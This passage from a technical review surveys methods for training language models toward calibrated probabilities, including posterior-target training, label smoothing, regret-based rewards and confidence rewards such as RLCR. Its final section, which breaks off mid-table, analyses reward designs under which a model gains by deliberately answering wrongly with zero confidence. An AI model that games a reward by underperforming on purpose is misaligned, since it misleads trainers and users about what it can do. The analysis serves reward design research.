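The gain that remains after temperature scaling counts against pure flattening. If a model states 90% for two kinds of question but is right 90% of the time on one and 50% on the other, a single temperature lowers both figures by the same amount. A lower NLL after temperature scaling therefore means the model has become better at distinguishing such cases or at choosing answers. Flattening also can't explain the accuracy gains, because temperature scaling doesn't change accuracy.

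But the scaled results are odd in two ways. WinoGrande questions have two options, so equal probabilities would give an NLL of 0.693. Every WinoGrande figure in the table is worse than that, even after scaling, although a high enough temperature would bring the NLL close to 0.693. On TruthfulQA, temperature scaling raised another trained model's NLL from 1.52 to 1.73, although a temperature of 1 would have left it unchanged. The researchers may have chosen the temperatures on questions unlike the test questions, or computed some scores over more tokens than the answer options. Either way, the untrained model might do better with a well-chosen temperature, and PPT's remaining advantage is only 0.02 to 0.14.

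PPT has a practical advantage that these scores don't reflect. The researchers tuned a separate temperature for each benchmark, which requires questions with known answers, whereas the PPT model became better calibrated without seeing any benchmark questions. This matters for open-world questions, where there may be no similar questions with known answers.

### Soft targets that contain no information

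Other experiments show that training can reduce overconfidence without teaching anything about uncertainty. Label smoothing takes a small share β of the probability away from the correct token and spreads it evenly over all K tokens in the vocabulary. The target for token k becomes

(1 − β) × 1[k is correct] + β/K

The smoothed part is the same for every example, so it contains no information about which answers are doubtful. In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on three ordinary instruction datasets, both without smoothing (β = 0) and with it (β = 0.1). Smoothing lowered the ECE on MMLU from 0.113 to 0.073 with one dataset, from 0.050 to 0.012 with another, and from 0.038 to 0.016 with the third. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point each time.

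Instruction tuning may have caused much of the overconfidence that PPT corrects, since Zhang and colleagues started from instruction-tuned models. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B had an ECE of 0.023 on a 42-language version of MMLU before instruction tuning and about 0.07 afterwards. With label smoothing, the ECE was between 0.03 and 0.04.

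PPT improves accuracy more, and more consistently, than label smoothing does. A direct test of whether the inference in the targets matters would be to train another model on the same stories with the posteriors randomly swapped between them. The targets would be just as spread out but would no longer fit the evidence. If that model became equally well calibrated, flattening would explain the calibration result. If only the correctly matched posteriors improved accuracy and the scaled NLL, the inference in the targets would explain those gains. Zhang and colleagues don't report this test.

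The flight task is the clearest case in which PPT mostly flattened the predictions. There are three flights, so equal probabilities would give an NLL of log 3, or 1.099. PPT lowered Llama's NLL from 2.91 to 1.25, which is still worse than equal probabilities. With temperature scaling, the best temperature for the original model was 100, the maximum allowed, which makes its probabilities almost equal. The best temperature for the PPT model was between about 4 and 7, and its NLL was then 1.08, only slightly better than equal probabilities, so it had learned very little that was useful about the flights.

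Its accuracy of 39.3% supports the same conclusion. Qiu and colleagues' version of Llama 3 8B, trained directly on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses, was right 75% of the time after five rounds. Inferring a traveler's preferences from a few choices is much like inferring an athlete's skill from a few matches, so a general method for such problems should have helped much more here.

Training on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses, which are single choices, makes a model more confident, whereas training on whole distributions makes it more cautious. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that models trained on the guesses put more probability on their chosen flight than the assistant's own softmax did. For a fair comparison, they had to make the assistant's probabilities more extreme by raising β from 1 to 4. Neither effect requires the model to learn how much doubt the evidence justifies.

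### Forward sampling

Zhang and colleagues also tried training on labels from forward sampling, which take less compute to produce. The program draws the hidden facts and the results together, and the drawn answer becomes the label. For the diving story, one run might give Jamie a rank of 81 with one set of results, and another might give a rank of 44 with different results. These labels are noisier, but the researchers could generate hundreds of times more examples.

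As with prior-data fitted networks, a model trained on enough such draws should learn the same posterior. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the target, because the two methods also used very different amounts of data. The table compares the resulting Llama models without temperature scaling, ordered by the untrained model's accuracy:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, posterior | Accuracy, forward | ECE, untrained | ECE, posterior | ECE, forward |
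|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 43.2% | 42.5% | 0.462 | 0.275 | 0.105 |
| WinoGrande | 58.1% | 55.4% | 0.289 | 0.094 | 0.072 |
| MMLU | 61.2% | 60.2% | 0.281 | 0.112 | 0.043 |
| HellaSwag | 66.8% | 64.4% | 0.196 | 0.064 | 0.222 |
| ARC-Challenge | 79.6% | 77.3% | 0.158 | 0.058 | 0.126 |

Forward sampling gave better calibration on the three benchmarks where Llama was least accurate and worse calibration on the two where it was most accurate. On HellaSwag, calibration was worse than with no training. A model that had become less confident on every question would produce this pattern, since low confidence is appropriate on hard questions but not on easy ones. This explanation is uncertain because ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

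Training on full posteriors improved calibration on both hard and easy benchmarks, which suggests that it did more than make the model equally cautious everywhere. It also gave better estimates than forward sampling on OpenEstimate, with a mean error of 23.3 compared with 27.7. Forward sampling had the better NLL on the flight task, at 1.11, but that is slightly worse than assigning equal probability to every option.

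### Programs written by a language model

The quality of these targets depends on programs that nobody checked individually. One story in the paper is a chat between pickleball coaches. Tariq and Leo win two doubles matches, one of them comfortably on a calm, cool morning, then narrowly lose to Sarah and Maya in strong wind. For one query, the program gives a probability of 0 that Tariq and Leo would comfortably win a rematch on a calm, cool morning.

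That can't be a sensible posterior. The program may have returned a probability such as 0.4 that was then rounded to 0. Or it may have used the scale from other queries, on which low numbers mean the first team is likely to win. A model trained on this label would learn to express certainty about something the story makes quite doubtful.

Wong and colleagues found subtler errors when they inspected their own programs by hand. A description might state that a canoe team's speed is the average of its rowers' speeds, while the code computes something else. Programs also failed to represent that an injured shoulder affects only later matches, until the researchers added code to handle the order of events.

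Such errors are common in programs that run without problems. In *Calibration, Not Compilation*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had language models write probabilistic programs to analyze data. Depending on the model, 15% to 47% of the programs that ran were statistically wrong, for example because they assumed that counts vary less than they do. Ordinary software tests found none of these errors. Checks that compared the programs' predictions with data found most of the errors the researchers had planted.

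These checks are hard to apply to PPT because an invented story has no data beyond its three or four results. One method, simulation-based calibration, doesn't need real data. It draws hidden facts from the program, simulates results from them, and checks whether the inference algorithm recovers the facts as often as it should. This can expose a faulty inference algorithm, but not a wrong assumption about the world, because the data come from the same program that is used to interpret them.

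Correct programs can still disagree when a story leaves out a detail they need. In the healthcare story, the program gives Taylor's group a near-certain chance of doing better than a group with a poor record, with an answer of 5 on a scale where 0 favors the first group. In the watchmaking story, a team that has won both its challenges faces a team with a mixed record, and the answer is 22. Neither story states how much luck matters, so each program includes its own assumption about it. A model trained on both has to predict which assumption the next program will use.

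Averaging over several programs would make the targets depend less on any single assumption. *Large Language Bayes* (Domke, 2025) has a language model write many programs for the same problem. It then weights each program m by the probability that the program gave to the observed data x:

p(z | x) ≈ Σₘ wₘ p(z | x, m), with wₘ proportional to p(x | m)

Here z is the quantity of interest. Suppose two programs for the diving story give Jamie's team a 95% and a 78% chance of winning the next round, and assign the observed results probabilities of 0.03 and 0.02. Normalizing those probabilities gives weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the weighted average forecast is 88%. With so few results, the weights stay close together, so the average reflects doubt about the assumptions.

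The method still depends on the set of programs, because the average leaves out any possibility that every program leaves out. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) points out that this kind of averaging assumes at least one program is adequate. Wong and colleagues also found that their language model wrote programs that were too similar, often copying the structure of the examples in its prompt.

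### Answers without reasoning

PPT trains a model to answer immediately. The prompt asks for a single whole number, and the loss applies to the model's probabilities for that number, so the model can't write down intermediate steps. In Filbry and colleagues' tests, models updated poorly without such steps and nearly perfectly with them. PPT therefore addresses the setting in which language models are weakest, but its results don't show whether it would help a model that reasons first. Zhang and colleagues suggest intermediate reasoning as future work.

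Adding reasoning would require changes to the training as well as a longer prompt. The Pyro program supplies the posterior but no written argument that leads to it, so there would be no reasoning examples for supervised fine-tuning. Reasoning also changes what the probabilities on the number tokens mean. After a model has calculated that Jamie's expected rank is 67, it should put nearly all its probability on "67". A target that spreads the probability from 20 to 95 would penalize it for reporting its result correctly. A reasoning model would have to state its uncertainty in words or numbers, and trainers would have to score that statement.

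## Reinforcement learning that rewards matching the posterior

Reinforcement learning suits models that reason before answering, because the reward can apply only to the final stated probability, without constraining the reasoning. In the most direct test of this idea, Sun and colleagues rewarded two 8-billion-parameter models for stating probabilities close to the computed posterior. The stated probabilities improved in all three domains, but the models' decisions often improved much less. A model could learn to state a good probability of hail and still decide whether to issue a warning on some other basis.

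### Two sources of bad decisions

Sun and colleagues ask a model for a probability q that an event will happen, and for a choice between two actions whose costs the prompt states. If p is the true posterior and ℓ(a, y) is the cost of action a when the outcome is y, the expected loss of the action is

L(a, p) = p × ℓ(a, 1) + (1 − p) × ℓ(a, 0)

Let a(p) be the best action when the probability is p, and a(q) the action that would be best if the model's stated probability were right. The model's actual choice, a, can differ from both. This gives three quantities:

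total regret = L(a, p) − L(a(p), p)

belief loss = L(a(q), p) − L(a(p), p)

optimization residual = L(a, p) − L(a(q), p)

The belief loss and the optimization residual add up to the total regret. Suppose the true chance of severe hail is 30%, a missed hailstorm costs 8 and a false alarm costs 2. A warning has an expected loss of 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 and no warning has one of 0.3 × 8 = 2.4, so the forecaster should warn. With these costs, a warning is the better choice whenever the chance of hail is above 20%. The researchers divide each quantity by the largest possible cost of a wrong action, here 8, to make problems with different costs comparable:

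| Stated probability | Action | Total regret | Belief loss | Optimization residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | No warning | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 15% | Warning | 0 | 0.125 | −0.125 |
| 25% | No warning | 0.125 | 0 | +0.125 |
| 25% | Warning | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A negative residual means that the action was better than the one the stated probability implied.

A model can make the right decision even when its probability is far off. Here, a model that stated 90% would also have no belief loss, because it would also give a warning. The researchers therefore repeat each decision with nine pairs of penalties, which put the threshold for acting at 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%. Only the 20% threshold lies between a stated 15% and a true 30%, so the average belief loss for that answer is 0.125/9, or 0.014.

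With thresholds spread over the whole range, this method leads back to the Brier score:

(q − y)² = 2 ∫₀¹ ℓ_τ(q, y) dτ

Here ℓ_τ(q, y) is the loss from acting on q when a false alarm has loss τ and a miss has loss 1 − τ. Training on squared error therefore prepares a model for users even when the trainers don't know how those users weigh the two errors.

For comparison, if the true probabilities are spread evenly, as in the researchers' diagnostic tables, choosing at random gives an average regret of about 0.22. Always avoiding the worse mistake, regardless of the evidence, gives about 0.08.

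### Where existing models go wrong

The researchers first tested existing models on the tables of past cases described earlier. When the tables had one feature or none, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro had no regret at any threshold with reasoning switched on. Regret appeared with three features and grew with five. These are some of the five-feature results, with 95% intervals that extend between 0.003 and 0.008 on either side:

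| Model | Reasoning | Total regret | Belief loss | Optimization residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | High | 0.016 | 0.026 | −0.010 |
| GPT-5.5 | Medium | 0.021 | 0.017 | 0.005 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | High | 0.022 | 0.016 | 0.007 |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 0.034 | 0.015 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Minimal | 0.045 | 0.011 | 0.034 |
| Llama 4 Scout | On | 0.049 | 0.039 | 0.010 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | None | 0.093 | 0.031 | 0.061 |

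For the stronger models with reasoning, most of the regret came from errors in the stated probability. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 stated probabilities that were about as good but used them less well. Qwen's probabilities were fairly good, but its regret was higher than that of a rule based only on the costs.

Some of the measured belief loss comes from ambiguity, because nothing in these tables indicates that only the number of active features matters. With three features, seven model settings each had a total regret of 0.005, all of it from belief loss. Taking the frequency among exactly matching rows as the right answer eliminated this loss in all seven.

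To find out why GPT-5.5's decisions and stated probabilities disagreed, the researchers gave it those probabilities without the table and asked only for a decision. With medium reasoning, its decisions matched the probabilities 100% of the time, compared with 98.4% when it had answered the two questions in separate conversations. The few earlier mismatches therefore probably arose because the model calculated a slightly different probability each time. Without reasoning, its decisions matched 87.7% of the time, no better than in its other results, so it had trouble with the decision itself.

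A model's decisions can also imply a probability. If it issues a warning at every threshold up to 30% and none from 40% upwards, it is acting as if the chance were between 30% and 40%. GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning always switched only once like this. On five-feature tables, Llama 4 Scout switched only once in 56% of cases and Qwen 3.6 in 45%. In the other cases, no single probability could explain all nine choices.

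### Four rewards

For training, the researchers compared four schemes that use three rewards. Belief-only training rewards the stated probability:

belief reward = 1 − (q − p)²

Decision-only training never asks for a probability. It rewards the action, using the largest possible cost M to put the regret on a scale from 0 to 1:

decision reward = 1 − [L(a, p) − L(a(p), p)] / M

Separate training gives half the examples the belief reward and the other half the decision reward. Sequential training uses a two-turn conversation. The model first states a probability and earns the belief reward, then sees the costs and chooses an action. The second turn has its own reward, which measures whether the action fits the stated probability:

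alignment reward = 1 − [L(a, q) − L(a(q), q)] / M

In the hail example, a model that states 15% and gives no warning earns a belief reward of 0.978 and the full alignment reward of 1, although its decision is wrong. If it states 15% but gives a warning, its alignment reward falls to 0.938. Sequential training therefore depends on the model stating an accurate probability in the first turn.

None of the three rewards depends on chance, so they avoid the overconfidence that standard GRPO causes when rewards are based on sampled outcomes. Decision-only training also trains the model on posteriors, though the model never has to state one.

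### Tables, hail and clinical notes

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B in three domains. The first used tables with 300 past cases and five features.

The second was weather forecasting with HailFinder, a network that experts designed in the 1990s to forecast severe weather in Colorado. Each prompt describes seven atmospheric variables in words and asks for the probability of significant or severe hail around Denver. A program computes the answer by averaging over the network's other variables. The researchers used 3,000 sets of conditions for training and another 500 for testing.

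The third used SimSUM, a collection of 10,000 synthetic patient records with clinical notes written by a language model. The model read a note, estimated the chance of pneumonia or a common cold, and decided whether to escalate the case. Training used 2,211 notes and testing used 500.

These domains test different skills. A table contains the evidence needed to estimate the probability, but the weather and clinical prompts give no base rates or likelihoods. To match HailFinder's posterior, a model has to know or learn how that network relates clouds and wind to hail, so training on it teaches the statistics of one domain at least as much as it teaches inference. In the clinical domain, the program computes the target from the patient's structured record, but the model sees only the note, which may express the same facts less clearly.

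### Better probabilities, but not always better decisions

The researchers tested every trained model in two formats. The model either stated a probability and chose an action in separate conversations, or did both in one conversation, choosing with the stated probability in context. The next table shows how much each scheme changed Qwen3-8B, with 95% confidence intervals. Negative numbers are improvements. The belief-loss column comes from the separate conversations, but its values are almost the same in the other format.

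| Domain | Training | Belief loss | Total regret, separate conversations | Total regret, same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | Belief only | −0.045 ± 0.012 | −0.031 ± 0.010 | −0.046 ± 0.011 |
| Tables | Decision only | −0.013 ± 0.012 | −0.015 ± 0.010 | −0.010 ± 0.012 |
| Tables | Separate | −0.048 ± 0.012 | −0.042 ± 0.010 | −0.042 ± 0.011 |
| Tables | Sequential | −0.046 ± 0.012 | −0.041 ± 0.011 | −0.046 ± 0.011 |
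| Weather | Belief only | −0.125 ± 0.014 | −0.024 ± 0.010 | −0.111 ± 0.015 |
| Weather | Decision only | −0.020 ± 0.006 | −0.184 ± 0.019 | −0.032 ± 0.007 |
| Weather | Separate | −0.136 ± 0.017 | −0.159 ± 0.019 | −0.123 ± 0.015 |
| Weather | Sequential | −0.136 ± 0.017 | −0.008 ± 0.006 | −0.122 ± 0.016 |
| Clinical | Belief only | −0.079 ± 0.013 | −0.025 ± 0.017 | −0.037 ± 0.015 |
| Clinical | Decision only | −0.035 ± 0.010 | −0.180 ± 0.023 | −0.073 ± 0.013 |
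| Clinical | Separate | −0.069 ± 0.013 | −0.153 ± 0.023 | −0.089 ± 0.014 |
| Clinical | Sequential | −0.076 ± 0.012 | −0.042 ± 0.014 | −0.114 ± 0.015 |

Every scheme that rewarded probabilities clearly improved them. Belief-only training cut the average squared error of Qwen's weather forecasts by 0.130, so a typical error before training was at least 36 percentage points. Always answering 50% would give a typical error of only 29 points if the true probabilities were spread evenly. Qwen could therefore have improved a good deal just by learning what HailFinder's probabilities usually are. Sun and colleagues don't compare the trained models with a constant forecast, so we don't know how much of the gain came from reading the evidence.

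The weather results show most clearly how little the decisions depended on the new probabilities. After belief-only training, Qwen's belief loss fell by 0.125, but its regret in separate conversations fell by only 0.024. Its actions matched its stated probabilities 16 percentage points less often than before. With sequential training, the match rate fell by 33 points. Qwen had learned to state a better probability and to follow one already in the conversation, but when it had to decide without stating one first, it mostly decided as it had before training.

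Decision-only training had the opposite effect. It reduced regret on the weather task by 0.184 in separate conversations, more than any other scheme, but reduced belief loss by only 0.020. When Qwen had to state a probability first in the same conversation, regret fell by just 0.032. Regret started lower in this format, but that can't fully explain the smaller drop, because separate training still reduced it by 0.123.

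The researchers suggest that decision-only training teaches a shortcut that bypasses probabilities. Part of the gain could come from learning to avoid the more heavily penalized mistake, which a model can do without using the evidence. But if a model chose correctly at all nine thresholds, its choices would be consistent with an estimate of the probability accurate to within about ten points, whatever probability it reported. Qwen may therefore have learned something like a probability that it doesn't report. Probes of its internal activity, such as those Tsvilodub and colleagues used on the flight models, could help distinguish the two explanations.

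### Llama's results

The results for Llama 3.1 8B follow some of the same patterns:

| Domain | Training | Belief loss | Total regret, separate conversations | Total regret, same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | Belief only | −0.051 ± 0.011 | −0.007 ± 0.018 | −0.064 ± 0.013 |
| Tables | Decision only | +0.005 ± 0.016 | −0.075 ± 0.018 | −0.022 ± 0.018 |
| Tables | Separate | −0.050 ± 0.011 | −0.104 ± 0.017 | −0.072 ± 0.013 |
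| Tables | Sequential | −0.012 ± 0.011 | +0.004 ± 0.013 | −0.021 ± 0.014 |
| Weather | Belief only | −0.466 ± 0.051 | +0.228 ± 0.051 | +0.042 ± 0.014 |
| Weather | Decision only | −0.002 ± 0.005 | −0.126 ± 0.013 | −0.010 ± 0.009 |
| Weather | Separate | −0.183 ± 0.012 | −0.114 ± 0.012 | −0.062 ± 0.010 |
| Weather | Sequential | −0.045 ± 0.006 | +0.011 ± 0.008 | +0.034 ± 0.010 |
| Clinical | Belief only | −0.015 ± 0.010 | −0.008 ± 0.011 | −0.021 ± 0.011 |
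| Clinical | Decision only | −0.022 ± 0.011 | −0.137 ± 0.018 | −0.030 ± 0.012 |
| Clinical | Separate | −0.010 ± 0.010 | −0.094 ± 0.018 | −0.018 ± 0.012 |
| Clinical | Sequential | −0.001 ± 0.010 | +0.002 ± 0.008 | −0.004 ± 0.011 |

The belief-only row for weather is hard to trust. The probability question is identical in both formats, yet the paper reports that belief loss fell by 0.466 in one and 0.053 in the other. The large rise in regret in that row may be equally unreliable.

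Sun and colleagues describe the two models' results as consistent overall, but sequential training worked much less well for Llama than for Qwen. It slightly increased Llama's regret on the weather task in both formats and had no clear effect on the clinical task. Only separate training reduced regret by more than the margin of error for both models in every domain and both formats. Decision-only training did so in every case except Qwen on tables in the same-conversation format.

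The researchers trained only one LoRA adapter for each scheme, model and domain, so the confidence intervals reflect only the choice of test cases. Differences between training runs may be larger than these intervals suggest. In a follow-up on tables that used only four of the nine thresholds in training, sequential training reduced Qwen's regret in separate conversations by about 0.07, compared with 0.041 in the main experiment. Less varied training probably didn't cause the larger gain, so small differences between the schemes may not mean much.

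### New costs and a third action

That follow-up tested whether Qwen could handle unfamiliar costs by training it with thresholds of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% and testing it on the other five. In separate conversations, regret at the new thresholds fell by 0.033 with belief-only training, 0.025 with separate training and 0.070 with sequential training, all within 0.004 of the changes at the trained thresholds. Belief-only training never involves costs, so every threshold was new to the model trained that way. Decision-only training would have been the most informative case, but in this experiment it brought no clear improvement even at the trained thresholds.

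The other test added a third action to the clinical task, deferring the decision. Suppose either mistake carries a loss of 5 and deferring always carries a loss of 1.5. Deferring is then best when the probability of infection is between 30% and 70%, because either of the other actions would have an expected loss above 1.5. The researchers tried six such ranges without further training.

In separate conversations, Qwen's regret fell by 0.123 ± 0.019 after decision-only training and 0.120 ± 0.019 after separate training. The other two schemes reduced it by less than 0.04. Llama's regret fell by 0.072 ± 0.016 and 0.085 ± 0.016 with the first two schemes and showed no clear change with the others. A model that had learned only a fixed rule for two actions would have no obvious way to use the third, so these results are some evidence that decision training taught a more graded sense of the risk.

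In both tests, the researchers evaluated each adapter only in the domain it was trained on. They did not test, for instance, whether training on tables improves hail forecasts.

### Exact answers on causal graphs

*Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training on one kind of question transfers to others. Each prompt fully describes a random network of ten two-valued variables, including every probability. "Association" questions ask for a distribution after an observation, and "intervention" questions ask for it after someone forces a variable to take a value. "Counterfactual" questions ask what would have happened, given an observation, if someone had forced a variable to take a different value.

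The researchers trained versions of Qwen2.5 with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters on 8,000 questions of one kind at a time. The reward was

0.8 × 1[D(q, p) < 0.01] + 0.2 × format score

where D is the total variation distance, which for a two-valued variable is just the difference between the stated and the true probability. After rounding to two decimals, only an exact match passes. If the posterior is 0.74, an answer of 0.70 earns nothing for accuracy, while Sun and colleagues' belief reward would give it 0.998.

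For the 7B and 32B models, reinforcement learning gave higher accuracy than supervised fine-tuning on association and intervention questions, and also when the test questions were of a different kind from the training questions. The comparison favors reinforcement learning in one respect, because those models reasoned before answering while the supervised ones answered immediately. Even before either kind of training, the 32B model did better on association and intervention questions with reasoning than the supervised fine-tuned 32B model did without it.

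After training, the larger models more often removed one or two variables at a time instead of writing out the full sum. In a network of this size, the full sum for a question about one variable given another can involve 256 combinations of the remaining eight for each possible answer. Each combination is a product of up to ten probabilities, so there are many chances to make a mistake. The larger models also made fewer errors such as confusing an intervention with an observation, according to another language model that checked 80 solutions of each kind.

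Before reinforcement learning, the 3B model attempted the calculation but rarely succeeded. Afterwards, it usually just stated a number. On counterfactual questions, supervised fine-tuning did better than reinforcement learning at every model size, and hints about the right method didn't help.

Lu and colleagues conclude that the method needs a model that already succeeds some of the time. The strict reward is probably part of the reason. They sampled 32 answers per question. If a model has a 1% chance of success on each answer, all 32 will be wrong for 72% of questions. Those 32 answers then get the same reward, apart from differences due to formatting, so GRPO has no better answer to reinforce. A graded reward would still favor the closest answer.

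Letting the model find its own method may be an advantage. When Sileo and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train small models on parsing and pathfinding problems from Reasoning Core, models trained on targets that spelled out a correct algorithm's steps did worse on other tasks than models trained on targets with only the final answer. They have published no comparable result for posteriors. The version of the library that scored posterior distributions was released without any reinforcement learning experiments. The later version has one such comparison, in which Qwen2.5-3B reached 38.6% on a set of algorithmic reasoning tasks and 62.5% on MMLU. However, that version no longer requires posteriors as answers, and they report no score on a probability task for the experiment.

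### Consistency with the model's own beliefs

A trainer without a generative model can still reward a language model for following Bayes' rule. *BASIL* (2025) asks a model for its prior, likelihoods and posterior, and checks whether they are consistent with the rule. One of its two methods fine-tunes the model on the 600 most consistent answers. The other trains the model to prefer the more consistent of two possible posteriors.

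This reward can't correct a bad prior. Suppose a model believes that half of all patients have a disease when only 1% do, and that a test is positive for 80% of the sick and 40% of the healthy. After a positive test, the answer consistent with these beliefs is a 67% chance of disease, so training would reinforce that answer, even though the correct one is 2%.

### Rewarding the decision to keep looking

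The computed posterior can also show when a model has enough evidence. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trained vision-language models to search for hidden answers. In one game, a red cylinder is under one of four cups. After the model lifts cups 1 and 3 without finding it, cups 2 and 4 are equally likely, so a reward based on the outcome would give a guess of cup 4 full marks half the time.

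Their reward instead comes from a program, the "teacher", that knows the exact posterior and looks ahead to see what each action would reveal. If π(u | b) is the probability that the teacher would take action u given the posterior b, then

reward = log π(u | b)

In the cups game, lifting another cup earns a reward of about 0, and guessing earns −7.42 whether or not the guess is right. The training compares several possible next actions at the same point in the game. It subtracts the average reward of the other actions from each action's reward, without GRPO's division.

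The researchers trained three Qwen models with 4 or 8 billion parameters on a set of games called HiddenGames. They tested the models on new games of the same types, on visual puzzles called Pro-Worlds, and on RoboQuest, a set of simulated kitchen tasks for which nobody can compute a posterior. Accuracy rose in all nine combinations of model and test, by 17.1 percentage points on average, whereas GRPO with a reward for the final answer reduced it by 1.0 point. On RoboQuest, the smaller Qwen3-VL model's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 61.2%.

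Before each action, the models also write down which answers they still consider possible. The researchers tried rewarding this statement as well as the action, or instead of it. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-4B, with the same amount of training data in all three trained versions:

| Reward | HiddenGames | Pro-Worlds | RoboQuest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.5% | 18.2% | 34.0% |
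| Action | 35.3% | 23.9% | 55.5% |
| Action and stated belief | 35.9% | 21.7% | 45.8% |
| Stated belief | 24.6% | 14.6% | 19.7% |

As in Sun and colleagues' experiments, rewarding what the model said didn't by itself improve what it did. But here, rewarding the action also brought the model's statements and actions closer together. When the evidence was insufficient and their own statement still listed several answers, untrained models committed to one answer on 3% to 68% of turns, depending on the model and the test. Trained models did so on 0.1% to 2.2% of turns.

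The trained models improved by collecting more evidence before they answered, but they were no better at interpreting it. On five of the HiddenGames tasks, Sin and colleagues found that answering with more evidence added an average of 26.7 points, while less accurate answers at the same level of evidence took away 8.5, for a net gain of 18.1 points. On RoboQuest, collecting more evidence accounted for almost the entire gain.

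Much of what transferred may therefore be a tendency to look longer before answering. The reward penalizes a premature answer far more than an unnecessary step, so a model that always looked longer would also score well. When the trained models answered did depend partly on the evidence. On HiddenGames, when Qwen3-VL-4B's statement named just one answer, the model committed on 66% of turns if the evidence had ruled out the others and on 32% if it hadn't. But across all the trained models, about 10% of attempts ended without an answer, compared with about 1% for the two untrained Qwen3-VL models.

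## Training on real outcomes and on correctness

For most real-world questions, nobody can compute a posterior, but trainers can often find out later whether an answer was correct or an event happened, and score the model's stated probability against that result. These outcomes are noisy targets, but they come from the world, so errors in a generative model don't affect them. Some trainers use them to teach a model how likely its own answers are to be correct, and others use them to teach it to forecast events.

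### Confidence in one's own answer

Reasoning models usually train on a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, so nothing in the reward discourages overconfidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a Brier term and call the method Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR). The model reasons, gives an answer and states a confidence q. With y = 1 for a correct answer and y = 0 for a wrong one,

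reward = y − (q − y)²

If the answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only at q = p, so honest confidence is optimal. The average reward is then p², so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be correct. An answer with a 60% chance of being correct gets 0.36 on average, and one with a 30% chance gets 0.09. Without the correctness term, they would get −0.24 and −0.21, and a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would score higher than both, at 0.

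Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the examples, so the text often lacked the necessary evidence. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and on six other datasets covering trivia, math, science and common sense:

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Brier, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other datasets | ECE, other datasets | Brier, other datasets |
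|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The model trained only on correctness has an ECE and a Brier score equal to its error rate, as it would if it stated 100% confidence every time. RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA, with little loss of accuracy. Most of this gain came from getting the overall level of confidence right, since stating 62% on every question would have given a Brier score of 0.235. On the other datasets, RLCR roughly halved the untrained model's ECE to 0.21, which is still large.

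The researchers also trained on 15,000 math problems. The ECE on math was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with the correctness reward alone. In one variant, the model first imitated 500 analyses of uncertainty written by DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. This variant had the best calibration, but its accuracy on other subjects dropped significantly.

Damani and colleagues suggest that RLCR transfers partly because the right confidence for each question changes as the model gets better at the task, so the model can't simply memorize it. A computed posterior, by contrast, stays the same however capable the model becomes. Confidence training can also transfer without reinforcement learning. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that supervised training of GPT-4.1-mini on confidence in some domains also improved calibration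 on medical and legal questions.

A model's confidence in one answer doesn't show how likely each alternative is. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to list several answers, each with its own confidence, and scores every one. If only one answer can be correct, the confidences must add up to at most 1, so the list resembles a posterior learned from outcomes. On a medical dataset where several diagnoses could be correct, Qwen3-8B's lists of three contained 0.77 correct diagnoses on average, compared with 0.65 for three separate responses from a model trained to give one answer. But the first diagnosis in the list was correct 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model.

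### Rewards that make giving up pay

A small change to the RLCR reward can teach a model to answer wrongly on purpose. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out which rewards avoid this. Let f(q) be the reward for a correct answer with confidence q and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. An honest model with probability p of being correct expects

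V(p) = p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p)

When honesty is optimal, the slope of V is f(p) − g(p), so a better answer never lowers the expected reward as long as a correct answer gets at least as much reward as a wrong one at every level of confidence. Since f should rise with confidence and g should fall, trainers only need to check this condition near q = 0.

RLCR passes because both rewards are 0 at 0% confidence. Doubling the Brier term makes f(q) − g(q) equal to 4q − 1, which is negative below 25%. V(p) is then p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below one half, so on those questions the model does best to give a wrong answer with 0% confidence, which earns a reward of 0. If trainers instead add the logarithmic score to the correctness reward, the model does better to answer wrongly with 0% confidence whenever its chance of success is below about 65%.

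Tan and colleagues tested these predictions on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. The table shows its accuracy on HotpotQA questions with some paragraphs removed, and on the easiest questions from DeepMath, a set of math problems:

| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
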